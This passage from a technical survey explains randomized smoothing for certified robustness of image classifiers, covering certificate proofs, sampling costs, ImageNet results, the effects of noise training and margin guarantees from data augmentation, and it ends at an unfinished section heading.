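Define the overlap of the two noise distributions as the probability mass they share. It equals one minus their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. The points where f returns A are one such set. So for a clean input x and a changed input x′,

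A's share at x′ ≥ pA − (1 − overlap)

and A keeps its majority whenever pA is above 1.5 − overlap. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the same reason why smoothing works with any model: the noise distributions around nearby inputs overlap heavily, so bounds can depend on the vote share and the size of the change alone. If no noisy version of x could ever also be a noisy version of x′, the overlap is zero and no vote share is high enough for a certificate.

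For Gaussian noise the overlap is 2Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ). At σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 leaves an overlap of 0.62. With the same σ and pA = 0.9, the rule above certifies changes up to 0.52, compared with 0.64 from the theorem. Even with a unanimous vote, the rule certifies no more than 1.35σ. The theorem certifies a larger radius because it compares the two densities point by point instead of reducing them to a single overlap value. Both methods need the same two inputs, the vote shares and the pair of noise distributions.

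Earlier proofs were valid, but they always certified a smaller radius than the vote withstands because they compared the distributions less precisely. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence and trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet. They used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can affect the published result of a noisy computation, and treated pixels as the records. Li and colleagues replaced these inequalities with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, their formula gives a radius of about 0.52. Cohen and colleagues found that their own radius was moderately larger than Li's and much larger than Lecuyer's.

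### The certificate belongs to the vote

The theorem applies to any function f, including a random one, so it holds regardless of the network's depth, weights or training. A badly trained network gets low vote shares and small radii, and the practical reason for training on noise is to raise those shares.

With σ = 0.1, the network with the thin slab is right on 99.9996% of noisy copies, so the vote has a certified radius of about 0.45. But the network's own answer is wrong at a distance of 0.01 from the same input. The certificate covers only the vote, so someone who certifies the vote and then runs the network once per image to save time has no certificate for the answers they use.

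### From a finite number of votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure takes an input, a noise level σ and a tolerated failure probability α, usually 0.001:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as a guess for A.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger set of n noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes k for the guessed class.
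3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for pA from k and n.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of pA at which k or more votes out of n would have probability exactly α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to fingerprints for recognising known images, writes it as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, or zero if k is zero. The true share is at least this large with probability 1 − α.

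The second step needs fresh samples because the class that leads the first count may owe its lead partly to luck, and counting those votes again would inflate the estimate of its share. A wrong guess does less harm, because only one class can have a share above one half. The wrong class's bound will almost certainly fall below that, and the procedure will abstain. The last step sets pB to one minus the bound, which assumes that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. When those votes are split among several classes, the proven radius is smaller than it could be.

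These are the radii for σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | 90% vote for A | All vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| Exact shares | 0.64 | unlimited |

When 90% of the votes agree, a few thousand copies give a radius close to the exact one. Large radii need many more copies. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which for 100,000 votes is 0.99993 and gives a radius of 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues mention roughly 100,000 samples for 4σ, but by their formula it takes about 218,000, and 5σ takes 24 million. Each noise level therefore has a practical maximum radius. In their plots, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops to zero.

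Predicting a class without a radius takes far fewer copies. A separate procedure compares the counts of the two most common classes and abstains if the gap could plausibly be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can also try to make the program abstain. Inside the certified radius, the winner of the exact vote cannot change, but its lead can become very small. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a change of length 0.6 might leave A with only 53% of the vote, and a program with 100 noisy copies would then almost always abstain. The certificate rules out a different answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a program with a limited number of votes will answer. Requiring A to keep at least 60% of the vote would certify a bigger lead,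 but it reduces the radius here from 0.64 to 0.51.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

Later gains came from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy inputs. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can also clean up the noisy copies. The model and classifier together are still a function f, so the certificate needs no new proof. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the cleaned-up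 images it was most likely to misclassify. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass.

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not reported | 500 |
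| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 |

The bottom row has the best comparable figures from 2025 and 2026, but they rest on only 100 images. From sampling error alone, the true value behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The 2022 diffusion method, with some fine-tuning, reached 68% in the same comparison, so the improvement at radius 0.5 is six images. Progress since 2019 is still clear. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56% at radius 1.5, which is almost exactly the length of the change that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon.

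The other figures from 2026 are lower. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.6% at radius 0.5, and its certificate depends partly on a vote and partly on a built-in limit on the network's slope. Networks with such a limit can now certify ImageNet pictures without a vote, but the best result that Zargarbashi and colleagues quote for them is 41.2% at radius 0.14. A smoothed ResNet-50, a standard image network, reaches 56.1% at that radius.

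Tables like this one slightly overstate how well smoothing works, because each column shows the result for whichever noise level does best at that radius, whereas a real system has to commit to one level. With no robustness required, the 2019 classifier got 67% of images right at σ = 0.25 but only 44% at σ = 1.0, the level needed for radius 3.0.

Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but the attacker's change might then alter the choice, and the theorem requires the votes on the original and changed images to use the same noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with two votes. The first selects a noise level, and this selection cannot change within the vote's own certified radius. The second classifies the image at that noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. They checked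 the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

On ImageNet, their single system certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In their tests, the 2022 diffusion method with a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better at the first two radii, with 64.4% and 34.8%, but certified nothing at 2.0, because the largest radius it can certify at this noise level with the 10,000 votes they used is 1.60. The single system is a workable compromise between noise levels, but it requires about 60% more computation.

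### The cost of sampling

Certifying one image with 100,000 votes requires running the network 100,000 times. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that the 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours at that speed. Large diffusion models can be far slower. Lei and colleagues timed one method at 52 minutes per image, even with a tenth of the usual votes.

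The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer copies. When Lei and colleagues cut the number from 100,000 to 10,000 for one of their networks, the time per image fell from 53 seconds to 6, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 62.6%. Other researchers adapt the number to the image, by stopping once the radius has settled or by using fewer copies for easy images. In tests by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10, two such methods used on average 7,281 and 5,883 copies instead of 10,000. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace sampling in the space of images with calculations in the much smaller space of class probabilities, and report a nearly tenfold reduction in computation.

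Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. They compare its predictions with real votes on a set of calibration images and subtract a safety offset from every later prediction. On four datasets, the share of images that were both correct and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from real votes over 10,000 noisy copies. Preparing the second network takes as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images by voting, so the method saves computation only in heavy use.

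These results call for caution, first because the main comparison allowed both methods a failure rate of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%. Second, the guarantee covers the exact vote around an image drawn the same way as the calibration images, but users receive the second network's answer. An attacker's altered image is not drawn that way, so the proof does not rule out a wrong answer from the second network.

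### Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a guarantee that takes less computation and does cover altered inputs. They run the ordinary certificate only on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. For each new image, a substitute test draws one noisy copy and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class is above a threshold. A false approval occurs when the test approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. They set the threshold so that false approvals occur at a rate of at most 5% on average over future images, whatever changes the attacker makes within the radius r.

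The calibration relies on the half-space formula again. An approval can only be false if the ordinary certificate would have rejected the clean image, so the method counts how often the substitute approves noisy copies of rejected calibration images. An attacker can raise this rate by moving the images, and the formula limits by how much. To stay below 5% under attack, the rate on unaltered calibration images has to be below

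Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75, so the threshold has to become much stricter as the radius grows. The method adds one imaginary false approval to the count as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration images the measured rate cannot fall below 0.2%, and no threshold can meet the limit for r = 0.75.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 0.14, the ordinary certificate reached a certified accuracy of 56.1% with 2,000 passes through the network per image. The substitute reached 48.5% with 51 passes, 50 of them for the vote that chooses the label. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 47.6% with the ordinary certificate and 28.0% with the substitute. Running the ordinary certificate whenever the substitute failed to approve an image recovered the full share of approved images at radius 0.14, but still took 829 passes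 per image.

The method gives up the guarantee for individual images. The 2019 procedure limits the failure probability to 0.1% for each input separately. An average rate of 5% allows 500 false approvals in 10,000 attacked images, and they may all fall in one rare class. The average is also taken over calibration sets, so a particular set can do worse. In one test without any perturbation, the measured rate was 5.79%. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for jobs that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate. The method also assumes that the clean images come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which image to submit, as well as how to alter it, can look for the kinds of image on which the method fails most often.

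## What noise training contributes to the vote

The certificate holds for any base classifier, whether or not it was trained on noise. But an image gets a certificate for its correct label only if the network gives that label to more than half of the noisy copies, and a network trained only on clean images rarely does so.

### Why an ordinary network votes badly

At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 27.7 away from the original. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph usually have similar values, and independent noise on every pixel destroys that pattern. Clean and noisy images therefore occupy practically separate parts of the input space, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Ordinary training uses no images from the noisy part, so the network's answers there are largely accidental.

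Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in 2026, using the standard voting procedure at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 noisy copies per image:

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise training | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

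*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of individual classes when the vote uses ordinarily trained networks. At σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of 0%, while one class had 98%. The most likely explanation is that the network gave nearly every noisy picture the same label. Such a vote can be nearly unanimous and have a large certified radius, but it is wrong for most pictures. Much weaker noise also reduced accuracy. At σ = 0.12, the accuracy of the median class was 15% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet, compared with 91% and 78% without noise.

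Gao and colleagues found the same dependence across four image datasets, including one of German traffic signs. They ran the vote with 10,000 noisy copies on networks with and without noise training, raising the noise level in steps. Accuracy collapsed at a much lower noise level in the networks without noise training. Those networks were already losing accuracy on unattacked images by the time the noise was strong enough for the vote to resist attacks.

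### Why a low noisy loss helps the vote

Cohen and colleagues justified noise training with a short inequality. Let q(z) be the probability that the network gives to the correct class at the point z. Noise training minimises the average of −log q(x + ε), the cross-entropy loss on noisy copies. A vote depends on all the copies together, so a more natural target is the loss of the averaged prediction. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

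−log( average of q(x + ε) ) ≤ average of −log q(x + ε)

The right-hand side is the noisy loss, so pushing it down also pushes down an upper limit on the loss of the averaged prediction. (Mohapatra and colleagues call the noisy loss a lower bound, which has the inequality the wrong way round.)

The averaged prediction uses probabilities, while the vote counts labels, but a similar bound covers the count. Whenever the network mislabels a copy, some other class has a probability at least as high as the correct one, so q is at most one half and the loss on that copy is at least log 2, or 0.693. If L is the average noisy loss at x, then

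pA ≥ 1 − L/0.693

where pA is the vote share of the correct class. A noisy loss of 0.1 guarantees a share of at least 0.86, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.53. Above 0.35, the bound no longer guarantees a majority.

This links the training objective to the certificate, but only for one input at a time. Ford and colleagues found a large gap between accuracy on noisy training images and on noisy test images, so a low loss on the training images is weak evidence about a new image, whose votes still have to be counted.

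The inequality can also be very loose. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the copies and 0.001 on the other 10%. The noisy loss is 0.70, while the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.12. Nearly all of the noisy loss comes from that 10%, and the vote is correct without them. Classifying them correctly would increase the radius, but a network with limited capacity might do better to classify most copies of another image correctly.

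### The best classifier for blurred data

Adding noise to every training example blurs the data distribution, so the ideal noise-trained classifier is the best classifier for the blurred distribution. Pal and Sulam (2023) used this idea in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* to study when noise training helps the vote. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and assume that training always finds the best possible classifier. Let h(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. Ordinary training then gives the classifier that outputs 1 wherever h(x) is at least one half.

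For noisy data, the classifier needs the probability of label 1 given a noisy input z. If p is the density of the clean data, this is

( average of h(z − v) p(z − v) ) / ( average of p(z − v) ), over the noise v

Pal and Sulam's version of the formula leaves out the data density p and averages h over the noise. This is correct only if the data are equally dense everywhere within reach of the noise. Their main theorems still hold because they claim only that certain distributions exist, and a uniform density can be chosen for those. But the simplified formula can be badly wrong for photographs, which fill very little of the space of possible images.

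With a finite training set, the full formula becomes a vote among the training examples, each weighted by the noise density at its distance from z. Gao and colleagues study this weighted vote and prove that the ideal noise-trained classifier can reproduce any labelling of the training set until the noise reaches a critical level, above which some labellings become impossible.

The critical case is one example whose label differs from all the others. It keeps its label only as long as its own weight is larger than the combined weight of the rest. If there are N examples and the others are all at distance D from it, Gaussian noise has to satisfy

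σ < D / √(2 log(N − 1))

For 50,000 examples, the limit is a little over a fifth of D. To test this kind of effect, Gao and colleagues gave MNIST digits random labels and trained a network on them 30 times at each noise level. Without noise, the network memorised every label, but its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Noise training therefore makes a network less able to fit fine detail in the labels, which does harm only when the detail is real rather than accidental.

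### When noise training hurts and when it helps

In Pal and Sulam's analysis, whether noise training helps or hurts depends on the interference distance, their term for the gap between the separate pieces of the region where the ordinary classifier outputs 1. They use the smallest gap to prove that noise training can hurt and the largest to prove that it can help.

In the harmful case, the pieces are balls. Inputs inside a ball have label 1 with probability above one half, and inputs outside the balls always have label 0. The training noise is uniform over a ball of radius α and the voting noise over a ball of radius β, and every gap between pieces is wider than both radii. Noise added to a point in one piece therefore cannot reach another piece, so blurring only mixes in zeros from outside. As a result, the noise-trained classifier predicts 1 on a smaller ball than it should, and the vote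 shrinks that ball again, whereas without noise training only the vote shrinks it. For these distributions, any amount of training noise increases the error of the vote.

A one-dimensional example proves that noise training can help. The data are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. The label is 0 between −0.02 and 0.02 and 1 elsewhere. The voting noise is uniform over an interval 0.93 wide.

- With ordinary training, the base classifier answers 1 on a total length of 0.46. That is 49.5% of the width of the voting noise, just short of a majority, so the vote returns 0 for every input and is wrong on 92% of the data.
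- With training noise 0.1 wide, the blurring fills the gap. Even at its centre, 60% of the noise reaches points with label 1, so the base classifier answers 1 on the whole length of 0.5. The vote now returns 1 for every input and is wrong on only 8%.

If the gap is 0.06 wide instead of 0.04, the same training noise can no longer fill it. The noise-trained classifier is identical to the ordinary one on the data, and the vote is wrong on 88% of inputs with either classifier.

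The example is valid but somewhat unusual. For an input in the middle, 46% of the noisy copies fall outside the range of the data, where the example assumes that the base classifier outputs 0. The smoothed classifier is also constant over the data in both cases, so noise training only determines which of the two constants it returns.

Pal and Sulam's theorems are about ordinary error, the share of clean inputs that the vote gets wrong. Error under attack is at least as high, so their results give a lower bound on it, but they do not show how much higher it is. A correct label with 51% of the vote adds nothing to ordinary error, yet at σ = 0.5 its certified radius is about 0.01. A training method could therefore reduce ordinary error and still leave most images with radii too small to be useful.

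Their experiments have the same limit. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and tested each one with a range of voting noise. Some level of training noise always gave a more accurate vote than none, but the best level was not necessarily the voting level. The guarantee still holds when the two levels differ, because the radius formula contains only the voting noise, and training noise affects the radius only through the vote shares. However, the training level that gives the most accurate vote on clean images may not give the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

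Pal and Sulam take these results as a sign that real image classes have small interference distances. They found the predicted pattern in artificial data made of discs in a square, where noise training helped only when the discs were close together. For photographs, there is a simpler explanation. Real networks fail badly far from any clean image, and training on noisy images would help with that regardless of the gaps between regions. Pal and Sulam's theory excludes such failures because it assumes that ordinary training produces the right answer everywhere. They also note that nobody knows how to determine the interference distance of a real dataset efficiently.

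### Shrinking regions and unequal classes

A vote can also shrink the region that belongs to a class. Mohapatra and colleagues measure a region by the smallest ball that contains it, and prove that any bounded region shrinks once the noise is strong enough. With two classes in d dimensions, the region disappears when the noise level σ exceeds R√(2/d), where R is the radius of that ball.

Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d. Once that exceeds R, most noisy copies land outside the ball, even when the noise is added at its centre. In high dimensions, a ball therefore disappears at about σ = R/√d, a somewhat smaller σ than the theorem requires. For the CIFAR-10-sized classifier that is right within 5.71 of x and wrong beyond, about 99% of the noisy copies of x are classified correctly at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.11, the noise has a typical length of 6.1, and practically all of the copies are misclassified.

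Smoothing can also shrink regions that extend to infinity. With two classes, any region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space shrinks back from the tip of the cone by a distance proportional to σ. Only a flat boundary avoids this effect, which is consistent with smoothing leaving a linear classifier unchanged.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every valid image lies within √d/2 of a uniform mid-grey. By the theorem, a class whose region stayed inside that ball could not get any certificates at σ above 0.71. Cohen and colleagues certified many images at σ = 1.0, so the class regions of their noise-trained networks must extend well beyond the range of valid images, where noise training supplies labelled examples.

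It does this unevenly. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same noise in training and voting, and recorded the accuracy of the best and worst class:

| Noise σ | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius | Average radius of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
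| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

In one comparison at σ = 1.0, the vote was right on 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. This is still much better than ordinary training, where class accuracies at σ = 0.12 ranged from 0% to 100%. Noise training pushes the regions outwards while the vote pulls them in, and the two effects partly cancel. At σ = 0.25, training on ten noisy copies of each image per step instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68%, but with fifty copies it fell to 48%.

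Noise training can even create the imbalance by itself, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove for data on a line. Suppose two classes are equally common, with class A always at 0 and class B at −1 in 90% of cases and at 11 in the other 10%. An ordinary classifier with its boundaries halfway between these points classifies all three correctly, and a vote with σ = 3 keeps all three answers correct. Training with the same noise moves the boundary at −0.5 to about −1.45, because the blurred class A is slightly denser around −1 than the blurred class B, a tenth of which is far away on the other side. The point −1 then gets only 44% of its votes for B, and the accuracy of class B drops from 100% to 10%.

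### Training aimed at the vote

Noise training only pushes down a loose bound on the quantity that matters, so several groups have tried to train for the vote more directly. In 2019, Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. At each step, they drew several noisy copies of a training image, averaged the network's probabilities over them, and looked for a small change to the image that made this average prediction as bad as possible. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the changed image. The certificate still comes from counting votes after training, so it is valid even if the attack doesn't find the worst change, and a weak attack only results in smaller radii.

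In 2020, Jeong and Shin proposed a method that needs less computation. It adds a consistency penalty to ordinary noise training. The penalty increases when the network gives different predictions for noisy copies of the same image. The certified radius grows steeply as the vote becomes unanimous, so getting the copies to agree can enlarge it considerably, provided they agree on the right label. Averaging several noise-trained networks also reduces disagreement. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 41.4% to 48.4%.

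The method of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) uses a diffusion model to clean up each noisy copy before an unchanged classifier labels it. The classifier was never trained on noisy images, but the denoiser was, because diffusion models learn by reconstructing images from noisy versions. Training the denoiser on noise instead of the classifier requires no labels, and the same denoiser can be used with many classifiers.

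These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, taking the best noise level for each radius:

| Training method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Adversarial training of the vote (Salman and colleagues, 2019) | 56% | 45% | 28% | 20% |
| Consistency penalty (Jeong and Shin, 2020) | 50% | 44% | 24% | 17% |
| Denoiser, unchanged classifier (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
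| Denoiser, retrained classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The first three rows all use a ResNet-50, so the differences between them come mainly from the training. Adversarial training is clearly better than plain noise training at every radius, with the largest proportional advantage at radius 3.0. The denoiser's lead in 2022 is harder to interpret because it was used with a much larger and more accurate classifier. At radius 3.0 the denoiser did worse than adversarial training, probably because very heavy noise removes so much of the picture that the denoiser has to fill in the missing detail and sometimes produces the wrong object. Retraining the classifier on denoised images recovers much of this loss in the 2025 figures, although those are based on only 100 test images.

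The average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero, is a common but poor summary of such results. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mohapatra and colleagues, it is practically the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, even though accuracy on the worst class falls by half. A useless classifier can also score well. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" is right 10% of the time, and its votes are always unanimous. With 100,000 votes and σ = 1.5, each correct picture gets a radius of 5.7, so the average is 0.57, higher than any average in the table above for networks that had learned something.

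The average also gives far more weight to progress on easy images than on hard ones. Raising a vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to the radius, while raising one from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues made both criticisms in 2024 and found that training methods had improved the average partly by concentrating on easy images at the expense of hard ones. Certified accuracy at several fixed radii is a better measure in this respect because it makes the trade-off visible.

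### A claim to certify without noise training

Lin and colleagues claim that their Laplace-Bridged Smoothing keeps the formal guarantee without any noise training. Their reported results are striking. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ordinarily trained network reached a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0, 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. The method replaces the real vote with a calculation:

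1. Run the network once on the clean image and treat everything before its last layer as a linear function of the input.
2. Use this linear model to work out how noise would spread the network's class scores, and approximate the spread by a Gaussian distribution. The calculation also allows for some uncertainty in the weights of the last layer.
3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.
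4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often class A has the highest probability, and put a lower confidence bound on this share into the usual radius formula.

The confidence bound in the last step covers only the sampling error from the Dirichlet distribution. The certificate depends on the share of real noisy copies that the network labels A, which can differ by any amount from the share estimated from the Dirichlet samples if the earlier approximations fail. Lin and colleagues prove that the conversion from Gaussian to Dirichlet is accurate when the scores vary little. They don't prove a comparable result for the linear approximation, which they justify for small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 27.7, and a deep network is very unlikely to stay linear over that distance.

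Their own comparison shows that the approximation fails. To certify an image at radius 0.5 with this noise level, class A needs at least 84% of the vote. The calculation gives the correct class at least that share on 81.1% of the images. But when Lin and colleagues ran the real vote on ordinarily trained networks, the correct class won a certifiable majority on only 8.4%. With 100,000 noisy copies, the real procedure would almost never fail to detect a share of 84%. If both results come from the same network and test images, as the comparison implies, the calculated share is far too high for at least 72% of the images.

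The theorem therefore doesn't support these certificates. They can't apply to the real vote, which gets most of the images wrong, and Lin and colleagues don't separately prove that the label their calculation returns is robust. That label comes from the network's output on the clean image, so it probably changes whenever an attack changes the ordinary network's answer. Carlini and Wagner made ordinary CIFAR-10 networks give a randomly chosen wrong label using changes with an average length well below 1.0. That result is hard to reconcile with certificates at radius 1.0 for three quarters of the images. Running a standard attack on those images would be a simple way to test the certificates.

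## How much noisy data a guarantee needs

Guaranteeing robustness for a whole training procedure, unlike certifying one input, requires stating in advance how many examples and noisy copies are enough. A single classifier without a vote usually needs more copies than is feasible. When training is combined with a vote, the numbers needed depend heavily on what one assumes about the data.

### Every classifier that fits the data

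Many classifiers can fit the same training set, and training may end at any of them. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, therefore studied the worst one. Suppose that a flat boundary can separate two classes. Add M labelled artificial points, and consider all the linear classifiers that fit both the original and the added points, where a point exactly on the boundary counts as fitted. Then

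worst margin = smallest distance from an original point to the boundary, over all these classifiers

If the worst margin is positive, any method that fits the augmented data must keep its decision boundary some distance from every original point. Without augmentation, the worst margin is zero, because one can always move a separating boundary until it touches a training point.

Adding fewer than d + 1 points never makes the worst margin positive, wherever they lie, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can still shift or tilt until it touches an original point. If the boundary with the largest margin is already known, d + 1 points are enough, though augmentation is then unnecessary. In that case, d of the points go on the boundary with one label and the last goes in the middle of them with the other label, so that no other boundary fits.

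Ordinary augmentation moves each training point only a limited distance, so some datasets need at least as many added points as original ones to guarantee a margin above zero. Rajput and colleagues give an example in which one class lies along a steep parabola, with its points spaced so widely that the tangent at any one stays clear of the neighbourhoods of all the others. If one point has no altered copy, its tangent still separates the classes but touches that point, so the margin is zero. A single pass of noise training on CIFAR-10 makes one noisy copy of each of the 50,000 training pictures, so these minimum counts are easy to reach, but they only concern whether the margin is zero.

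To find how large a margin random noise can force, suppose that each added point is a training point moved by a length r in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − α,

worst margin ≤ r √( (2 ln M + 2 ln(1/α)) / d )

The proof takes the boundary with the largest margin and slides it towards one class until it touches a noisy copy. Because of the √d gap between random and worst-case directions, noise moves a typical copy only about r/√d towards the boundary, and the furthest of M copies about r√(2 ln M / d). The boundary can therefore come about that close to the original points and still classify all the training data correctly.

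For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. With 50 million noisy copies, or 1,000 per picture, and α = 0.01, the worst margin is at most 12.1% of the noise length. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, which has a typical length of 5.54, the limit is 0.67. Doubling the number of copies raises the limit only from 12.1% to 12.2%, and raising it to 50% would take about 10¹⁶⁵ copies.

### Longer noise that keeps the classes apart

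The limit is proportional to r, so longer noise raises it. Let m be the largest margin that any linear classifier has on the original data. With noise of length about m, forcing a margin close to m takes exponentially many noisy copies. But random noise mostly moves points parallel to the boundary, so it can be much longer than m before any copies cross it.

Rajput and colleagues prove that the noisy classes remain separable with high probability for noise lengths up to roughly m√(d/ln N), where N is the number of copies of each training point. The printed proof drops a factor of 2 in an exponent, so the permitted length is shorter by a factor of √2. If the noise is longer than about 15m√d, 16d noisy copies of one training point almost always make separation impossible, even when there are only two training points.

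Within the permitted range, and with N at least some constant times d,

worst margin ≥ (r / 2√2) √( ln(N/d) / d )

This holds because the copies of a training point surround it, and a flat boundary with all of them on one side cannot cut through the region they enclose. The boundary therefore stays outside any ball that fits inside that region, and the formula gives the radius of such a ball around the training point. With d² copies of each point and noise near the permitted length, the worst margin is a constant fraction of m.

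If CIFAR-10 consisted of two linearly separable classes, d² copies of each picture would be 9.4 million, or about 470 billion in total. The noise could be about seven times as long as m, and the guaranteed margin would be about m/8, provided the unspecified constant in the theorem is not too large. The number of copies is polynomial in the dimension, but the total is 47,000 times the number of noisy copies that Ford and colleagues used in their 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Rajput and colleagues leave open whether so many are necessary. They note that tightly clustered data need fewer, because copies of a few representatives can protect a whole cluster.

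In d dimensions, the convex hull of d or fewer noisy copies (the smallest convex region containing them) has no interior, and the hull of 2d copies contains the original point only half the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so it lies outside the hull of 1,000 noisy copies.

### Respectful classifiers and deep networks

The cage argument also covers some nonlinear classifiers, which Rajput and colleagues call respectful. If a group of data points with the same label fits inside a ball of radius R, a respectful classifier gives that label to every weighted average of the points. Linear classifiers that fit the data do this for any R. A nearest-neighbour classifier does so if R is less than half the distance between the classes.

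For noise no longer than R, the same lower bound on the margin holds, but some datasets now need about d + 1 copies of every training point to guarantee any margin at all. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million copies in total. Rajput and colleagues also prove that, for a dataset of two points, the lower bound is the best possible up to a constant. So if a classifier is respectful only over distances comparable to the desired margin, the noise has to stay that short, and the number of copies needed is exponential again.

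Nobody has shown that deep networks are respectful. Rajput and colleagues cite experiments in which networks often kept the same label along a straight line between two images of one class, but respectfulness requires the same label on every weighted average of thousands of noisy copies. A thin slab of errors close to a clean image violates this requirement, because some averages of the correctly labelled copies on either side fall inside the slab. The theory also requires the network to fit every noisy copy, and it guarantees margins only around training examples. Ford and colleagues, however, found far more errors on noisy test pictures than on noisy training pictures.

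The theory is too pessimistic in one respect, because training doesn't pick the worst classifier that fits the data. With a linear classifier and the logistic loss, gradient descent slowly approaches the largest margin even without augmentation. But that result doesn't carry over to distances in the input space of a deep network, so it helps little with images.

### Guarantees for new inputs

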